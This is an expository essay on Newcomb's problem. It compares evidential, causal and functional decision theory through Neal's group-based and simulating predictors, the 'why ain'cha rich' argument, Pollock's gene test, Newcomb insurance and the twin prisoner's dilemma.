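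People may also know their group but have little idea how its members choose. Their own choice is then evidence of what similar people do, and so of what the predictor forecasts for the group. Neal models such a chooser as initially treating every one-boxing rate as equally likely in each group, then excluding the rates that would make the stated accuracy impossible. With an accuracy of 70 percent and two groups of equal size, the chooser should be exactly 70 percent confident that the forecast is correct, given either act. If the groups make up 80 and 20 percent of the population, that confidence should be about 72 percent in the larger group and 63 percent in the smaller one.

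Choosers with definite opinions about the groups can assign probabilities to a correct forecast that are much further from the official accuracy. In one of Neal's examples, a member of the smaller group should think the forecast is right with probability 0.77 given one-boxing but only 0.29 given two-boxing. Neal treats this case as failing his conditions for a Newcomb problem, but EDT and CDT still disagree about it. The two probabilities add up to about 1.06, above the 1.001 threshold at which EDT favors one-boxing, and the expected values under EDT are $769,000 for one-boxing and $714,000 for two-boxing.

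### The philosophy student

Viger and colleagues' paper opens with a game show in which an oracle called Cassandra is right 99 percent of the time. The second contestant is a graduate student in philosophy, and she says that is all Cassandra asked her about. Her classmates have just scoffed at the first contestant for passing up $1,000. The student takes both boxes, finds the opaque one empty and goes home with $1,000.

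Neal objects that she isn't facing a Newcomb problem. She knows that philosophy students overwhelmingly take both boxes and that Cassandra knew nothing else about her, so she can work out before choosing that the opaque box is empty. Her situation is therefore like one in which both boxes are transparent, where EDT and CDT agree that she should take both.

This is right only if she is very sure how her classmates choose. Suppose she regards herself as typical, and thinks that either 90 percent of philosophy students take both boxes or 90 percent take one. Even if she is 99 percent sure that most take both, taking one box herself would raise her credence that most take one from 1 percent to about 8 percent. EDT would then assign an expected value of $83,000 to one-boxing and about $2,100 to two-boxing. It would recommend taking both boxes only if she were about 99.99 percent sure that most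 students do. Neal's diagnosis is better supported if she doesn't regard herself as typical. Having heard her classmates scoff, she would probably attribute a sudden urge to take one box to some quirk of her own, rather than treat it as evidence that most of them are one-boxers.

Neal also tries to repair the story by making the student a former military intelligence officer who has only just started philosophy, has never heard her fellow students discuss the problem, and hears no scoffing from the audience. If she considers herself a typical philosophy student, her choice is evidence of what the others do and therefore of Cassandra's forecast. But her background gives her reason to doubt that she is typical. Cassandra could be right about 99 percent of philosophy students and still be bad at predicting former intelligence officers.

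All choosers have this kind of private knowledge. Neal represents it by adding a second division of the population, which the chooser knows about but the predictor doesn't use. Suppose the predictor divides people into two groups of equal size and is right 70 percent of the time. If half of all people share the chooser's private trait, the chooser should still be 70 percent confident in the forecast. If only a fifth share it, the chooser's confidence should fall to 56 percent, while that of the other four-fifths should rise to about 73 percent. People with the rarer trait contribute less to the group statistics, so those statistics are a poorer guide to what they will do.

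At 0.56, the correlation is much weaker than the official accuracy suggests, but under EDT the expected value of one-boxing is still $562,000, compared with $439,000 for two-boxing. The predictor can limit this weakening by keeping its groups secret or making them narrow. A trait that seems unusual to the chooser may be common in a narrow group, and a chooser who doesn't know the groups can't easily tell whether it is.

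### One forecast for everybody

In Neal's impersonal Newcomb problem, the predictor makes the same forecast for everyone. It estimates what proportion of a population would take one box. If the estimate is more than half, every participant finds a million in the opaque box, and if it is less than half, nobody does. Participants know that either 80 percent or 20 percent of the population take one box, but they don't know which.

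A participant who starts with equal credence in the two possibilities and regards themselves as typical can use their own choice as evidence. Given that they take one box, the probability that most people do is

(0.5 × 0.8)/(0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8

The probability that most people take one box, given that a particular person takes both, is 0.2. Under EDT, the expected value is therefore $800,000 for one-boxing and $201,000 for two-boxing. Under CDT, the probability of the million is one half whichever choice the person makes, so the expected values are $500,000 for one-boxing and $501,000 for two-boxing.

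Like one who forecasts two boxes for everybody, this predictor cannot tell people apart. The correlation exists only from the point of view of participants who don't know what the majority does, but that is enough for EDT. The case also removes the distracting idea that someone has singled out the chooser and foreseen their choice.

The next table shows the average winnings if the game takes place in two populations of equal size, one of each kind.

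| Population | One-boxers' average | Two-boxers' average |
|---|---|---|
| 80 percent take one box | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| 20 percent take one box | $0 | $1,000 |
| Both populations together | $800,000 | $201,000 |

Two-boxers are $1,000 richer than one-boxers in each population, but across the two populations together, one-boxers are $599,000 richer on average. This reversal is an example of Simpson's paradox. It occurs because most one-boxers belong to the population in which everyone finds the million.

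### Why ain'cha rich?

One-boxers taunt two-boxers with the question "If you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?" Ahmed and Price (2011), in *Arntzenius on “Why ain’cha rich?”*, defend the argument behind it. They argue that everyone can see in advance that one-boxing has the higher average return in Newcomb problems, so CDT commits its followers to the option that foreseeably does worse. They conclude that if everyone knows a strategy will do better on average, it is rational to follow it, even if it is irrational according to CDT.

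The impersonal game is a good test because the taunt makes no sense there. If anyone in the population finds a million, everyone does, and two-boxers always leave with $1,000 more than one-boxers. Neal points out that two-boxers nevertheless expect to be poor and one-boxers expect to be rich, because each takes their own choice as evidence of what the majority does.

An evidential decision theorist can reply that this comparison uses the wrong people. Participants don't know which kind of population they are in, so they should consider the average over both kinds, where one-boxers do far better. Ahmed makes a similar reply about the ordinary problem. He grants that two-boxers do better among people whose opaque boxes have the same contents, but says nobody can justify using that subpopulation without begging the question.

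The reply is consistent, but it removes much of the argument's appeal. The taunt seemed to rest on an observable fact, that the people who leave with one box are rich. In a single impersonal game, nobody will ever observe one-boxers doing better. They do better only in an average over populations, one of which may not exist, weighted by the chooser's own credences. That average is EDT's score, and a causal decision theorist already agrees that EDT's score for one-boxing is higher.

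The ordinary group-based problem has the same structure. One-boxers average $770,000 overall and two-boxers $231,000, but within each group two-boxers average $1,000 more. The LessWrong essay *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality* responds to the charge that the predictor favours irrational people by contrasting it with an imaginary being who rewards people born with a particular gene, regardless of their choices. Neal's predictor is much closer to that being, because whatever they choose, members of B find the million and members of A have a 13.9 percent chance of finding it.

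The two-boxer's usual reply is that one-boxers were offered better options. Wolfgang Schwarz illustrates this in *Why ain'cha rich?* with a dinner where people who have endorsed CDT choose from a five-star menu, while people who have endorsed EDT choose between rotten rat meat and stale bread. The first group will eat better, but this is no evidence for CDT. Gallow presents the debate as a dialogue in *Riches and Rationality*, and his two-boxer concludes that rationality shows in how much wealth people create in the long run, not in how much they have.

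Another reply is to find cases in which followers of EDT end up poorer. The philosopher Frank Arntzenius proposed one about baseball. The Yankees beat the Red Sox 90 percent of the time. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before the chooser bets, a perfect predictor announces whether the bet will win. EDT recommends the Red Sox after either announcement, because a winning bet on them pays more than one on the Yankees and a losing bet loses less. According to Arntzenius, CDT recommends the Yankees. Over many games, people who bet on the Yankees gain an average of 70 cents per bet, and people who bet on the Red Sox lose 70 cents.

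Ahmed and Price object that the example is subtly incoherent, for reasons related to Dummett's point about learning of a past event before acting. They also object that Arntzenius averages over the wrong population of bets. Ahmed later explains the second objection in his book, arguing that what counts is what a chooser can foresee from the evidence they have when they choose. Among people who have just heard that they will win, those who bet on the Red Sox win more, and among people who have heard that they will lose, those who bet on the Red Sox lose less.

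Schwarz finds this argument for EDT unconvincing because it judges decision rules by their expected payoffs conditional on the act and the chooser's evidence, which already assumes EDT. He admits that his own preferred comparison, which holds fixed everything outside the chooser's control, favours CDT in the same way. In his view, each side has to decide which people face "the same choice" before it can compare how rich they are, and that decision already settles the dispute.

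*Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?* (Weatherson 2024) gives a more elaborate case. The chooser sees how a fair coin lands and then announces "Up" or "Down". A demon has already predicted, almost infallibly, what the chooser would announce after each result. The demon can't see the coin and tries to guess how it landed. After heads, Up pays more whatever the demon guesses, so everyone chooses it. After tails, the average payoffs are as follows.

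| | Demon predicted Up after tails | Demon predicted Down after tails |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 34 | 40 |
| Down | 22 | 44 |

EDT recommends Down, because the demon will almost certainly have predicted the choice and 44 is more than 34. Some recent versions of CDT recommend Up, because its two payoffs have the higher total. Someone who chooses Up after heads and Down after tails reveals the result of the coin toss to the demon, so after heads the demon guesses correctly and the chooser receives 40. Someone who always chooses Up leaves the demon guessing at random, and averages 220 after heads. Overall, followers of EDT average 42 and followers of these versions of CDT average 127.

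An evidential decision theorist could reply as Ahmed did to Arntzenius. After tails, followers of EDT receive 44 and their rivals average 34, so EDT's advice is better given the evidence at that point. EDT's followers lose out after heads, when everyone makes the same choice. This is a reasonable defence of EDT, but Weatherson is attacking the argument from riches, not EDT itself. If total winnings show which theory is correct, EDT fails in his game, and if they don't, the wealth of one-boxers doesn't show that EDT is correct. He also notes that the result depends on the largest payoff after heads, which is arbitrarily set at 400. If it were below 60, followers of EDT would win more overall, although this payoff doesn't affect what either theory recommends after tails.

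In 2019, Ian Wells had described a case in which followers of EDT pay to restrict their own later choices. Ahmed replied that the comparison was unfair, because followers of EDT and CDT have different evidence about what they will do later. Weatherson points out that the same is true in Newcomb's problem, where a follower of CDT expects an empty box and a follower of EDT expects a full one. If that difference makes a comparison unfair, the argument from riches is unfair to CDT as well.

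### Pollock's gene test

The two-boxer's argument from a friend who knows what is in the opaque box appeals to information the chooser doesn't have. The philosopher John Pollock gave a similar argument in *A resource-bounded agent addresses the newcomb problem* (2010), where he asks how the predictor makes its forecasts. Suppose it relies on a gene with two variants. People with one variant tend to take one box, so the predictor puts the million in the opaque box for them. People with the other tend to take both, so it leaves the opaque box empty. Once the contents are fixed, the chooser can take a test that reveals their variant.

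Pollock thought it uncontroversial that someone who has learned their variant from the test should take both boxes, whichever variant it is. He inferred that someone who hasn't taken the test should also take both. If the test costs $500, paying for it would waste money, since the chooser would take both boxes after either result.

EDT agrees with Pollock about what to do after the test but not before it. Suppose the predictor has an accuracy of 0.9, so one-boxing without the test is worth $900,000. Let c be the probability that the chooser has the favourable variant, given that they pay for the test. Paying and then taking both boxes is worth

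c × $1,000,000 + $1,000 − $500

This is more than $900,000 only if c is above 0.8995. If paying reveals nothing about the gene, and the chooser thinks each variant equally likely, c is 0.5 and the test is worth $500,500. EDT then recommends refusing the test, even if it were free. If someone were about to tell the chooser the result anyway, EDT would recommend paying up to $399,000 to stop them.

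EDT gives the opposite advice if the gene affects which decision rule people follow. Suppose most people with the favourable variant follow EDT, and most people with the other variant follow CDT. CDT followers would never buy the test, so buying it is a sign that someone follows EDT, and is therefore about as good evidence of the favourable variant as taking one box. If c is 0.9, paying and then taking both boxes is worth $900,500, which is $500 more than one-boxing. Neal makes this objection using the lesion that affects decision rules. It seems to him that EDT would recommend paying a small sum to learn whether one has the lesion, and then smoking whatever the result, which he finds clearly irrational. The calculation supports him if paying is itself good evidence that one doesn't have the lesion, but not otherwise.

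In his 2014 book, Ahmed answers that the chooser faces different problems before and after the test. Before the test, taking one box is evidence that the million is there, but once the chooser knows their variant, the act is no longer evidence about the box's contents. On his view, it can therefore be rational to take one box before learning the result and both boxes afterwards. Anyone who objects that the act has the same effects in both situations assumes that only effects matter, which is inconsistent with EDT.

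This answer shows that EDT is consistent, but its advice is still strange. People normally value information because it helps them choose between acts, whereas here the chooser would take both boxes after either result. A follower of EDT who pays $500 for the test is paying to make it rational, by their own standards, to take the other $1,000, and one who refuses a free test is avoiding knowledge that would make taking both boxes rational by those standards.

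Pollock's story has a different weakness. He first assumed that the gene influences only people's initial intuitions, and that people who have worked out the answer take both boxes whichever variant they have. If the variants are equally common, these people average $501,000, so the taunt about riches doesn't apply to them. Neal replies that the story is then not a Newcomb problem for them, because they have no reason to expect an empty box when they take both, and so EDT would agree with CDT. Pollock later allowed the predictor to use a more complex trait that also determines the final choice, but suggested that such a choice might not be voluntary. Neal regards this question about free will as irrelevant, since using a trait to predict a choice doesn't make it less voluntary.

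Neal suspects that single-gene stories fail to persuade one-boxers because they are unrealistic. He describes a town settled by Norwegians and Italians, where a predictor is 80% accurate. The Norwegians are mostly Protestant and have read *Peer Gynt*, and the Italians are mostly Catholic and have read *The Divine Comedy*. The predictor might be using church membership lists, library records, restaurant orders or bowling scores. The chooser doesn't know which of these matter or how they relate to taking one box. But Neal argues that if the chooser knew exactly how their choice and the forecast were connected, they would clearly do best to take both boxes, whatever the connection was. He thinks they should therefore take both even without knowing it.

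The town is more believable than the gene, but it doesn't answer Ahmed. If the chooser knows their own background and how the predictor treats people like them, their choice is no longer evidence about the forecast, and EDT also recommends taking both boxes. Suppose instead that the chooser knows only the general pattern, for example that Italians mostly take one box and that the predictor goes by church membership, and doesn't know which community they come from. Their choice is then still evidence about the forecast, so EDT recommends one box, and Neal cannot assume that two-boxing is clearly right. His argument relies mostly on cases in which the chooser knows enough for the correlation to disappear, and a one-boxer can accept his verdict in all of them.

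## Predictions made by simulating the chooser

A predictor who sorts people into groups can't take account of everything choosers know about themselves. But suppose the predictor scans the chooser's brain and simulates their deliberation in detail before filling the box. The simulated chooser has the same memories and thinks of the same arguments, so the prediction now takes the chooser's private thoughts into account.

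### Why near-perfect accuracy might need a simulation

Neal argues that a predictor could be right 99.99 percent of the time only by simulating the chooser's thoughts, and the room around them, faster than real life. Some people's choices depend on whether a certain memory happens to surface while they deliberate, or whether their pencil breaks in the middle of a calculation, and statistics about other people can't capture such details.

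In a 2005 blog post, *Dude, it's like you read my mind*, the computer scientist Aaronson imagines a chooser whose mind wanders to a summer camp called Kirkville, a counsellor named Andrew and some hidden candy bars. "Camp Kirkville", "Andrew" and "candy bar" have 27 letters in total, an odd number, so the chooser takes one box. Only a predictor who knew about the camp could have foreseen this. Aaronson concludes that predicting the choice is "you-complete", meaning that anyone who can do it could predict everything else about the person too.

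One of his readers objected that the predictor might need to model only a small part of the brain. Aaronson replied that people could base the choice on any feeling or memory they liked, though most people probably don't. Suppose a predictor that doesn't use a simulation is always right about people with settled views, but right only half the time about the fraction v who waver. Its accuracy is 1 − v/2, which falls below 0.9999 if more than one person in 5,000 wavers. Neal's claim is therefore plausible for the general public, but less so for a group of committed followers of EDT and CDT, whom a questionnaire might sort almost perfectly.

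Whether anyone could build such a simulation is another matter. Quantum mechanics rules out copying an unknown physical state exactly without disturbing it. Neal thinks that a coarser copy could probably still be conscious and much like the original, but that for some people it would quite often choose differently. (He notes that a predictor could easily duplicate an artificial intelligence running on an ordinary computer, but sets that case aside because Newcomb's problem is about human choosers.)

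### How CDT comes to recommend one box

Suppose the chooser knows that the predictor runs a single accurate simulation of them. Neal assumes functionalism, the view that whether something has a mind depends on how it works, not on what it is made of. On this view, the simulation is conscious. The simulation and the original both have the experience of being a person in front of two boxes, and neither can tell from that experience which of the two they are.

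The choice has a different effect in each case.

| The chooser is | The choice determines | Effect on the original's money of taking one box instead of both |
|---|---|---|
| the original | which boxes the original takes | −$1,000 |
| the simulation | whether the predictor puts the million in the box | +$1,000,000 |

Let s be the chooser's credence that they are the simulation, and assume that they want the original to have as much money as possible. CDT recommends one box when

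s × $1,000,000 > (1 − s) × $1,000

which holds when s is greater than 1/1001. If the chooser thinks the two possibilities equally likely, one-boxing is better by $499,500. No influence runs backwards in time, because the simulation finishes before the predictor fills the box.

CDT's calculation doesn't depend on the predictor's accuracy R. Under EDT, one-boxing is better by $999,000 × R when s = 1/2. At R = 1 this is twice CDT's figure, because EDT also treats the choice as evidence that the chooser's counterpart takes one box. At R = 1/2 the choice is no evidence about the counterpart, so the two theories give the same figure.

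Lewis came close to this argument in 1979, when he wrote that "the potentially predictive process par excellence is simulation" and imagined a replica of himself facing a replica of his predicament. Neal finds it strange that Lewis and others described such predictors without noticing that the chooser might be the replica. Neal made the argument in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning* (2006). Aaronson repeated his version in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013), where he wrote that a simulated chooser affects the predictor "in an ordinary, causal way".

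### Whether the chooser might be the simulation

A chooser who rejects functionalism may think that the simulation would behave like a conscious person without being conscious. Neal accepts that such a chooser could rule out being the simulation, because they know that they are conscious. He thinks they should then treat the predictor like one who uses statistics, and take both boxes.

But this makes a difference only if the chooser is very sure that functionalism is false. If they give functionalism a credence of f, and divide that credence equally between being the original and being the simulation, then s is f/2, and one-boxing is better under CDT whenever f is above about 0.002. Few philosophers of mind should be about 99.8 percent certain that a perfect simulation of a person would not be conscious.

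The credence can also be divided unequally. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, describe a predictor who tosses a coin. If it lands tails, the predictor simulates the chooser and fills the box according to the simulated choice. If it lands heads, the predictor fills the box at random. The forecasts are right 75 percent of the time. The question is how confident the chooser should be that they are the simulation.

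The question has the same structure as the Sleeping Beauty problem, in which experimenters wake a woman once if a coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails, and make her forget the first waking. "Halfers" say she learns nothing about the coin by waking, so her credence in heads should stay at 1/2. "Thirders" say it should be 1/3, because a third of the expected wakings follow heads. In the coin-tossing version of Newcomb's problem, a halfer has a credence of 1/4 in being the simulation and a thirder has a credence of 1/3. Under CDT, one-boxing is better by $249,250 for the halfer and by about $332,700 for the thirder.

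The difference matters only when the predictor is barely better than chance. If the predictor runs a simulation with probability t and otherwise guesses, R is 1/2 + t/2. The halfer's s is t/2 and the thirder's is t/(1 + t). CDT recommends one box to a halfer when R exceeds about 0.501, and to a thirder when R exceeds 0.5005, which is exactly EDT's threshold. This agreement reflects a more general result by Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein, which Cooper and colleagues build on. When the dependence comes entirely from exact copies, a thirder following CDT can always accept the policy that the chooser would have wanted to adopt beforehand.

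Cooper and colleagues also suggest that a chooser might identify with an accurate forecast even if the predictor simulates nobody, because the forecast will match whatever the chooser does. This is much harder to believe. A slip of paper with "one box" written on it may match the chooser's act, but that gives the chooser no reason to wonder whether they are the slip of paper. If it did, CDT would recommend one-boxing even against a predictor who used only church membership lists.

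The doubt also depends on the chooser being unable to tell the two situations apart. Aaronson points out that pinching oneself doesn't help, because the simulation feels the same pinch. A promise from the predictor that the chooser is the original doesn't help either, since an accurate simulation would include the same promise. But a slightly faulty simulation might have faults that a careful chooser can spot. Neal says that the chooser should then take one box if they find that they are the simulation, and both boxes if they find that they are not. The original would leave with $1,001,000, and the predictor would soon stop being accurate.

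### Whether a simulation would care

A simulated chooser never receives any money, and the predictor will presumably switch the simulation off soon after it chooses. If the chooser would not care about the original after learning that they were a simulation, only the possibility of being the original matters, and CDT recommends taking both boxes. *Simulation aware causal decision theory*, a LessWrong post that reaches the same conclusion as Neal, concedes that the argument may fail at this point.

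Aaronson stipulates that the chooser's goal is to maximise the earnings of the person in the real world. Neal argues that it would be unreasonable for a simulated chooser to be indifferent to that person, because their thoughts are nearly identical and the chooser, while deliberating, is never sure which of the two they are. He adds that people change from minute to minute, so someone who cared only about "me", and not about anyone who closely resembles them, would have no reason to care about their own future self.

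The comparison with a future self is questionable. A person's future self will remember today and carry on today's plans, whereas the original will remember nothing of what the simulation went through. An egoist could reasonably care about their future self but not about the original. But the argument requires very little concern for the original. If a simulated chooser values a dollar for the original at a fraction g of what it would be worth to them if they were the original, and s is one half, CDT recommends one box when g is greater than 0.001, so a chooser would have to be almost perfectly selfish to take both boxes for this reason.

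Anyone who can simulate the chooser so well might be simulating the whole story, with no original chooser and no money. Neal sets this more disturbing possibility aside, though he admits it would be a major concern in practice. It lowers the stakes but need not change the answer, because nothing the chooser does matters in that case. CDT recommends one-boxing if the chooser's credence in being a simulation whose choice affects a real person's box is more than a thousandth of their credence in being that person.

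### Whether this is still Newcomb's problem

Neal requires the chooser in Newcomb's problem to know the set-up, including that the predictor has already filled the box. A chooser who might be a simulation doesn't know this, so one could say that the case is not a Newcomb problem. Neal replies that if it isn't, and if near-perfect prediction requires simulation, then no Newcomb problem has a near-perfect predictor. If it is a Newcomb problem, CDT recommends taking one box. Either way, a one-boxer can't use the appeal of one-boxing at R = 0.9999 against CDT.

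This is a good reply if his claim about simulation is correct. A one-boxer can resist it by describing a highly accurate predictor whose methods leave no doubt about who is choosing. Such a predictor could use a questionnaire that separates committed followers of EDT from committed followers of CDT, though Neal could answer that its accuracy comes from statistics and should not tempt anyone to take one box.

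In the comments on *Simulation aware causal decision theory*, one reader objected that a theory is no longer CDT if it lets a choice affect an earlier prediction. The post's author replied that the predictor scans the original, the simulation chooses, the predictor makes the forecast, and the original chooses last. Only the simulation's choice affects the forecast. Another commenter compared the chooser to someone who knows they descend from a famous person but not whether they are a grandchild or a great-grandchild. Ordinary uncertainty of this kind causes no trouble for CDT, and it is hard to see why uncertainty about being a simulation should be different in principle.

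Cooper and colleagues distinguish the argument from theories on which a single decision influences both the act and the forecast. In the argument, the chooser influences only one of the two. A chooser who learned for certain that they were the original would therefore no longer have a causal reason to take one box.

### Several unreliable simulations

If the simulation is imperfect, the predictor might run it several times and predict the most common result. Neal shows that the chooser can then do slightly better by choosing at random.

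With only one simulation, randomising doesn't help, because the chance of finding the million rises in step with the chance of taking one box. Aaronson uses this to show that tossing a coin doesn't avoid the problem.

With three simulations, the predictor fills the box if at least two of them take one box. If the original and the simulations each take one box with probability p, independently of one another, the probability of this is

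q = 3p²(1 − p) + p³

and the original's expected payoff is

$1,000,000 × q + $1,000 × (1 − p).

Setting the derivative to zero gives p(1 − p) = 1/6,000, and the payoff is highest at the larger solution, p ≈ 0.99983. The expected payoff is then $1,000,000.08, eight cents more than from always taking one box. The original gains $1,000 by taking both boxes, and a single simulation that takes both doesn't change the prediction because the other two outvote it. The advantage grows when the prizes are closer together. With prizes of $2,000 and $1,000, the best policy is to take one box with probability 0.908, which raises the expected payoff from $2,000 to about $2,044.

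A chooser who doesn't know which of the four they are can reach the same policy while deliberating. They have a 1/4 chance of being the original, and a 3/4 chance of being a simulation. A simulation's choice matters only if the other two disagree, which has a probability of 2p(1 − p). One-boxing is therefore better than two-boxing by

(3/4) × 2p(1 − p) × $1,000,000 − (1/4) × $1,000

This is zero at p ≈ 0.99983. Two-boxing looks better if p is slightly higher, and one-boxing looks better if p is slightly lower, so the chooser settles at this value. EDT and CDT agree because Neal assumes that the chooser's evidence about the others comes from the probability p and not from the outcome of their own random draw. He thinks the result refutes the idea that the original and the simulations are one person who must always choose alike.

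Neal doesn't discuss a problem the formula raises for CDT, which permits the best policy here but doesn't guarantee it. If p is 0, the other simulations all take both boxes, so no single simulation can change the forecast. One-boxing is then worse by $250, so the chooser has no reason to switch. Anyone who starts with p below about 0.00017 will move towards always taking both boxes and end up with $1,000.

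Cooper and colleagues' general results have the same form. They consider cases in which other parts of the world depend on the chooser's probability of choosing each act, and prove that if the dependence is smooth enough, CDT allows the policy that is best in advance, given suitable beliefs about who one might be. In one of their examples, a woman's twin cooperates with probability 1/6 + 2p² − (4/3)p³ when the woman cooperates with probability p. The twin would cooperate with exactly this probability after running three simulations of her, following the majority with probability 5/6 and otherwise doing the opposite. The twin has to choose twice, which makes six simulations, so the woman should have a credence of only 1/7 that she is not a simulation. But in some cases where the dependence jumps suddenly at some value of p, no reasonable beliefs about being a simulation would always let CDT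 accept the best policy.

### Newcomb insurance

Neal also examines Newcomb insurance, a two-stage problem from Ahmed's 2014 book. The opaque box contains $100 if the predictor forecast that the chooser would take only that box, and nothing otherwise. The transparent box is empty. After choosing, but before opening anything, the chooser must bet on whether the forecast was right. Betting "right" wins $25 or loses $75, and betting "wrong" wins $75 or loses $25. Both bets would be fair if the predictor's accuracy, R, were 0.75, but it is higher. The total payoffs are as follows.

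| Plan | Forecast: one box | Forecast: two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| One box, bet right | $125 | −$75 |
| One box, bet wrong | $75 | $75 |
| Both boxes, bet right | $25 | $25 |
| Both boxes, bet wrong | $175 | −$25 |

The name comes from the two middle plans, which pay the same whatever the forecast was. Both plans that include betting "right" are dominated. Taking both boxes and betting "wrong" always pays $50 more than taking one box and betting "right", and taking one box and betting "wrong" always pays $50 more than taking both and betting "right".

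Yet once the chooser has taken the boxes, CDT and EDT both recommend betting "right". At R = 0.8 that bet gains $5 on average, and the other loses $5. A follower of CDT who decides one stage at a time therefore ends up with a dominated plan. Two-boxers complain that one-boxers could have done better whatever the forecast was. Ahmed argues that this complaint cannot count against EDT alone, because it applies to followers of both theories here. EDT favours taking one box and betting "right", which is worth $85 at R = 0.8 but is also a dominated plan.

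CDT has a further difficulty if the chooser selects a whole plan at the start. Let p now be the credence that the forecast was one box. Taking one box and betting "wrong" is worth $75, and taking both and betting "wrong" is worth $200 × p − $25, so taking both is better when p is above one half. But a chooser who leans towards taking both boxes has reason to think that the predictor foresaw it. As they become sure of taking both, p falls towards 0.2, and that plan is worth only $15. If they switch to one box, p rises towards 0.8 and taking both is worth $135, so their deliberation never settles. In the ordinary Newcomb problem the chooser's credence also shifts, but two-boxing is always worth $1,000 more.

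A chooser can avoid this by foreseeing that they will bet "right" and comparing only the two plans that include that bet. One-boxing is then better if p starts above one half, two-boxing is better if p starts below, and each choice reinforces itself. But the result depends on a first impression that may have little basis.

Neal argues that no predictor who relies on statistics could create this problem. He imagines a chooser with a button that switches between one box and two, and a timer that will make the current setting final at an unknown moment. A chooser following CDT would keep pressing the button and spend about half the time on each setting. The final choice would be as good as random, and nobody could predict it with accuracy above 0.75 without simulating the person's every distraction.

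A chooser who vacillates in this way also faces no conflict between the plan and the later bet. The forecast has only an even chance of being right about them, so betting "wrong" is worth $25 on average, and they can carry out their original plan. This supports Neal's view that the problem as stated is impossible for them. It may still be possible for followers of EDT, and for followers of CDT who foresee their own bet, since their choices may be quite predictable.

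If the predictor uses an accurate simulation, deliberation under CDT can settle on a stable plan. Suppose the chooser plans to take one box and bet "right", and expects their counterpart to do the same, for a payoff of $125. If they are the original, switching to both boxes and betting "wrong" would gain $50. If they are the simulation, switching would change the forecast and reduce the original's payoff from $125 to −$75. When the two cases are equally likely (s = 1/2), switching loses $75 on average, so the chooser stays with the plan that EDT recommends.

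This is the only ratifiable plan of the four, but in a variant where the transparent box contains $40, randomising is also stable. A chooser can settle into betting "wrong" and taking one box 65 percent of the time, with an expected payoff of $99.50. Neal adds the rule that a chooser should prefer the stable option with the highest expected payoff, which is one-boxing and betting "right". The rule is sensible, but it goes beyond comparing the causal effects of acts. Neal also doubts that near-perfect simulation is a reasonable assumption here, because even a tiny error in the copy could be magnified when a person is on the verge of changing their mind.

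## Correlations that run through a shared decision procedure

When a predictor works by simulating the chooser, CDT recommends taking one box only while the chooser might be the simulation, whereas functional decision theory (FDT) recommends it even to a chooser who knows they are the original. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) treats a decision as the output of a mathematical function that takes a chooser's beliefs, goals and observations and returns an act. If a predictor works out what the function returns, the forecast and the act both depend on the same output, much as two calculators on opposite sides of the world both show 7,336 for 6,288 + 1,048. The predictor can do this without a conscious copy of the chooser, for example by using notes on scratch paper that capture how the chooser reasons.

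Yudkowsky and Soares say that two systems "subjunctively depend" on a function when both compute it. They count causal dependence as a special case, as when a scribe copies down a calculator's answer and would have written something else if the calculator had shown something else. Coincidence doesn't count, because if a calculator in Paris and one in Tokyo both happen to be pink, buying a green one in Paris would not have changed the colour of the one in Tokyo. The relation doesn't need a common cause, since aliens who had discovered arithmetic independently would get the same sum as we do.

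### The formula and the graph

Yudkowsky and Soares write CDT and FDT with the "do" operator of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, where do(X = x) is an intervention that sets X to x in a graph of what depends on what. With V for the payoff and E for its expected value, each theory recommends the act a that maximises a different quantity:

EDT: E(V | Act = a)

CDT: E(V | do(Act = a))

FDT: E(V | do(F(x) = a))

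F(x) is the output of the chooser's decision procedure on input x, which includes the graph and the chooser's beliefs and observations. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares, 2020) defends the same theory and summarizes it with the slogan "Intervene on your algorithm, not on your action."

The arrows for Newcomb's problem run as follows:

output of the procedure → act → payoff

output of the procedure → forecast → contents of the box → payoff

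CDT intervenes on the act, which leaves the forecast unchanged. FDT intervenes on the output of the decision procedure, which both the act and the forecast depend on. If the predictor is right 99 percent of the time, setting the output to one-boxing makes the million 99 percent likely, for an expected value of $990,000. Setting it to two-boxing gives $11,000. EDT gives the same two figures, but it would do so for any equally strong correlation, whether or not it ran through a shared decision procedure.

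A follower of FDT who has worked all this out is almost sure that the box is full, yet she leaves the extra $1,000. Yudkowsky and Soares explain that to imagine taking both boxes, she must imagine her procedure returning "both", and in that case the box would probably be empty. They reject the dominance argument for the same reason. They argue that imagining a different act with the same forecast is like imagining that a working calculator shows 3,159 for the sum above while the sum is still 7,336.

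In *On Functional Decision Theory*, a post based on his referee report on the paper, Schwarz replies that when two-boxers consider taking one box, they imagine their decision function returning "one box" as well. In the case they imagine, the forecast is wrong, which is possible if the predictor sometimes errs. His reply seems right for an ordinary predictor. The calculator comparison works better when the predictor uses an exact model of the agent, because a function cannot return two different answers to the same input.

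### A twin and a lesion

The most natural example of an exact model is a prisoner's dilemma between twins. Two people who reason in exactly the same way sit in separate rooms, and each must cooperate or defect. The payoffs are those of Newcomb's problem, with cooperating in place of one-boxing and the twin's choice in place of the forecast. David Lewis argued in 1979 that the two are the same problem.

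CDT therefore recommends defecting, while EDT and FDT recommend cooperating. FDT does so because both twins run the same procedure, so its output determines both choices. FDT compares the $1,000,000 each twin gets if both cooperate with the $1,000 each gets if both defect.

FDT, like CDT, recommends smoking in the smoking lesion problem. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, smoking is worth $1,000 and avoiding fatal cancer is worth $1,000,000. The lesion makes people like smoking, but choosers can't tell whether they like it. The decision procedure therefore has two possible inputs, one with the liking and one without, and the lesion determines which it receives. The procedure's output for either input doesn't affect who has the lesion. If p is the probability of having the lesion, the expected value of smoking is higher than that of not smoking by p × $1,000, which is the value of smoking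 multiplied by the chance that the procedure receives the input with the liking.

Yudkowsky and Soares, however, recommend that philosophers abandon the example. They find it contrived that choosers are ignorant of their own desires, and they point out that in a population of EDT followers nobody would smoke, so there would be no correlation.

They also distinguish Newcomb's problem from the smoking lesion more simply. A follower of CDT would accept a binding commitment to take one box if the predictor hadn't yet looked, but would turn down one not to smoke. FDT applies the same distinction to the act itself, so its followers take one box and smoke.

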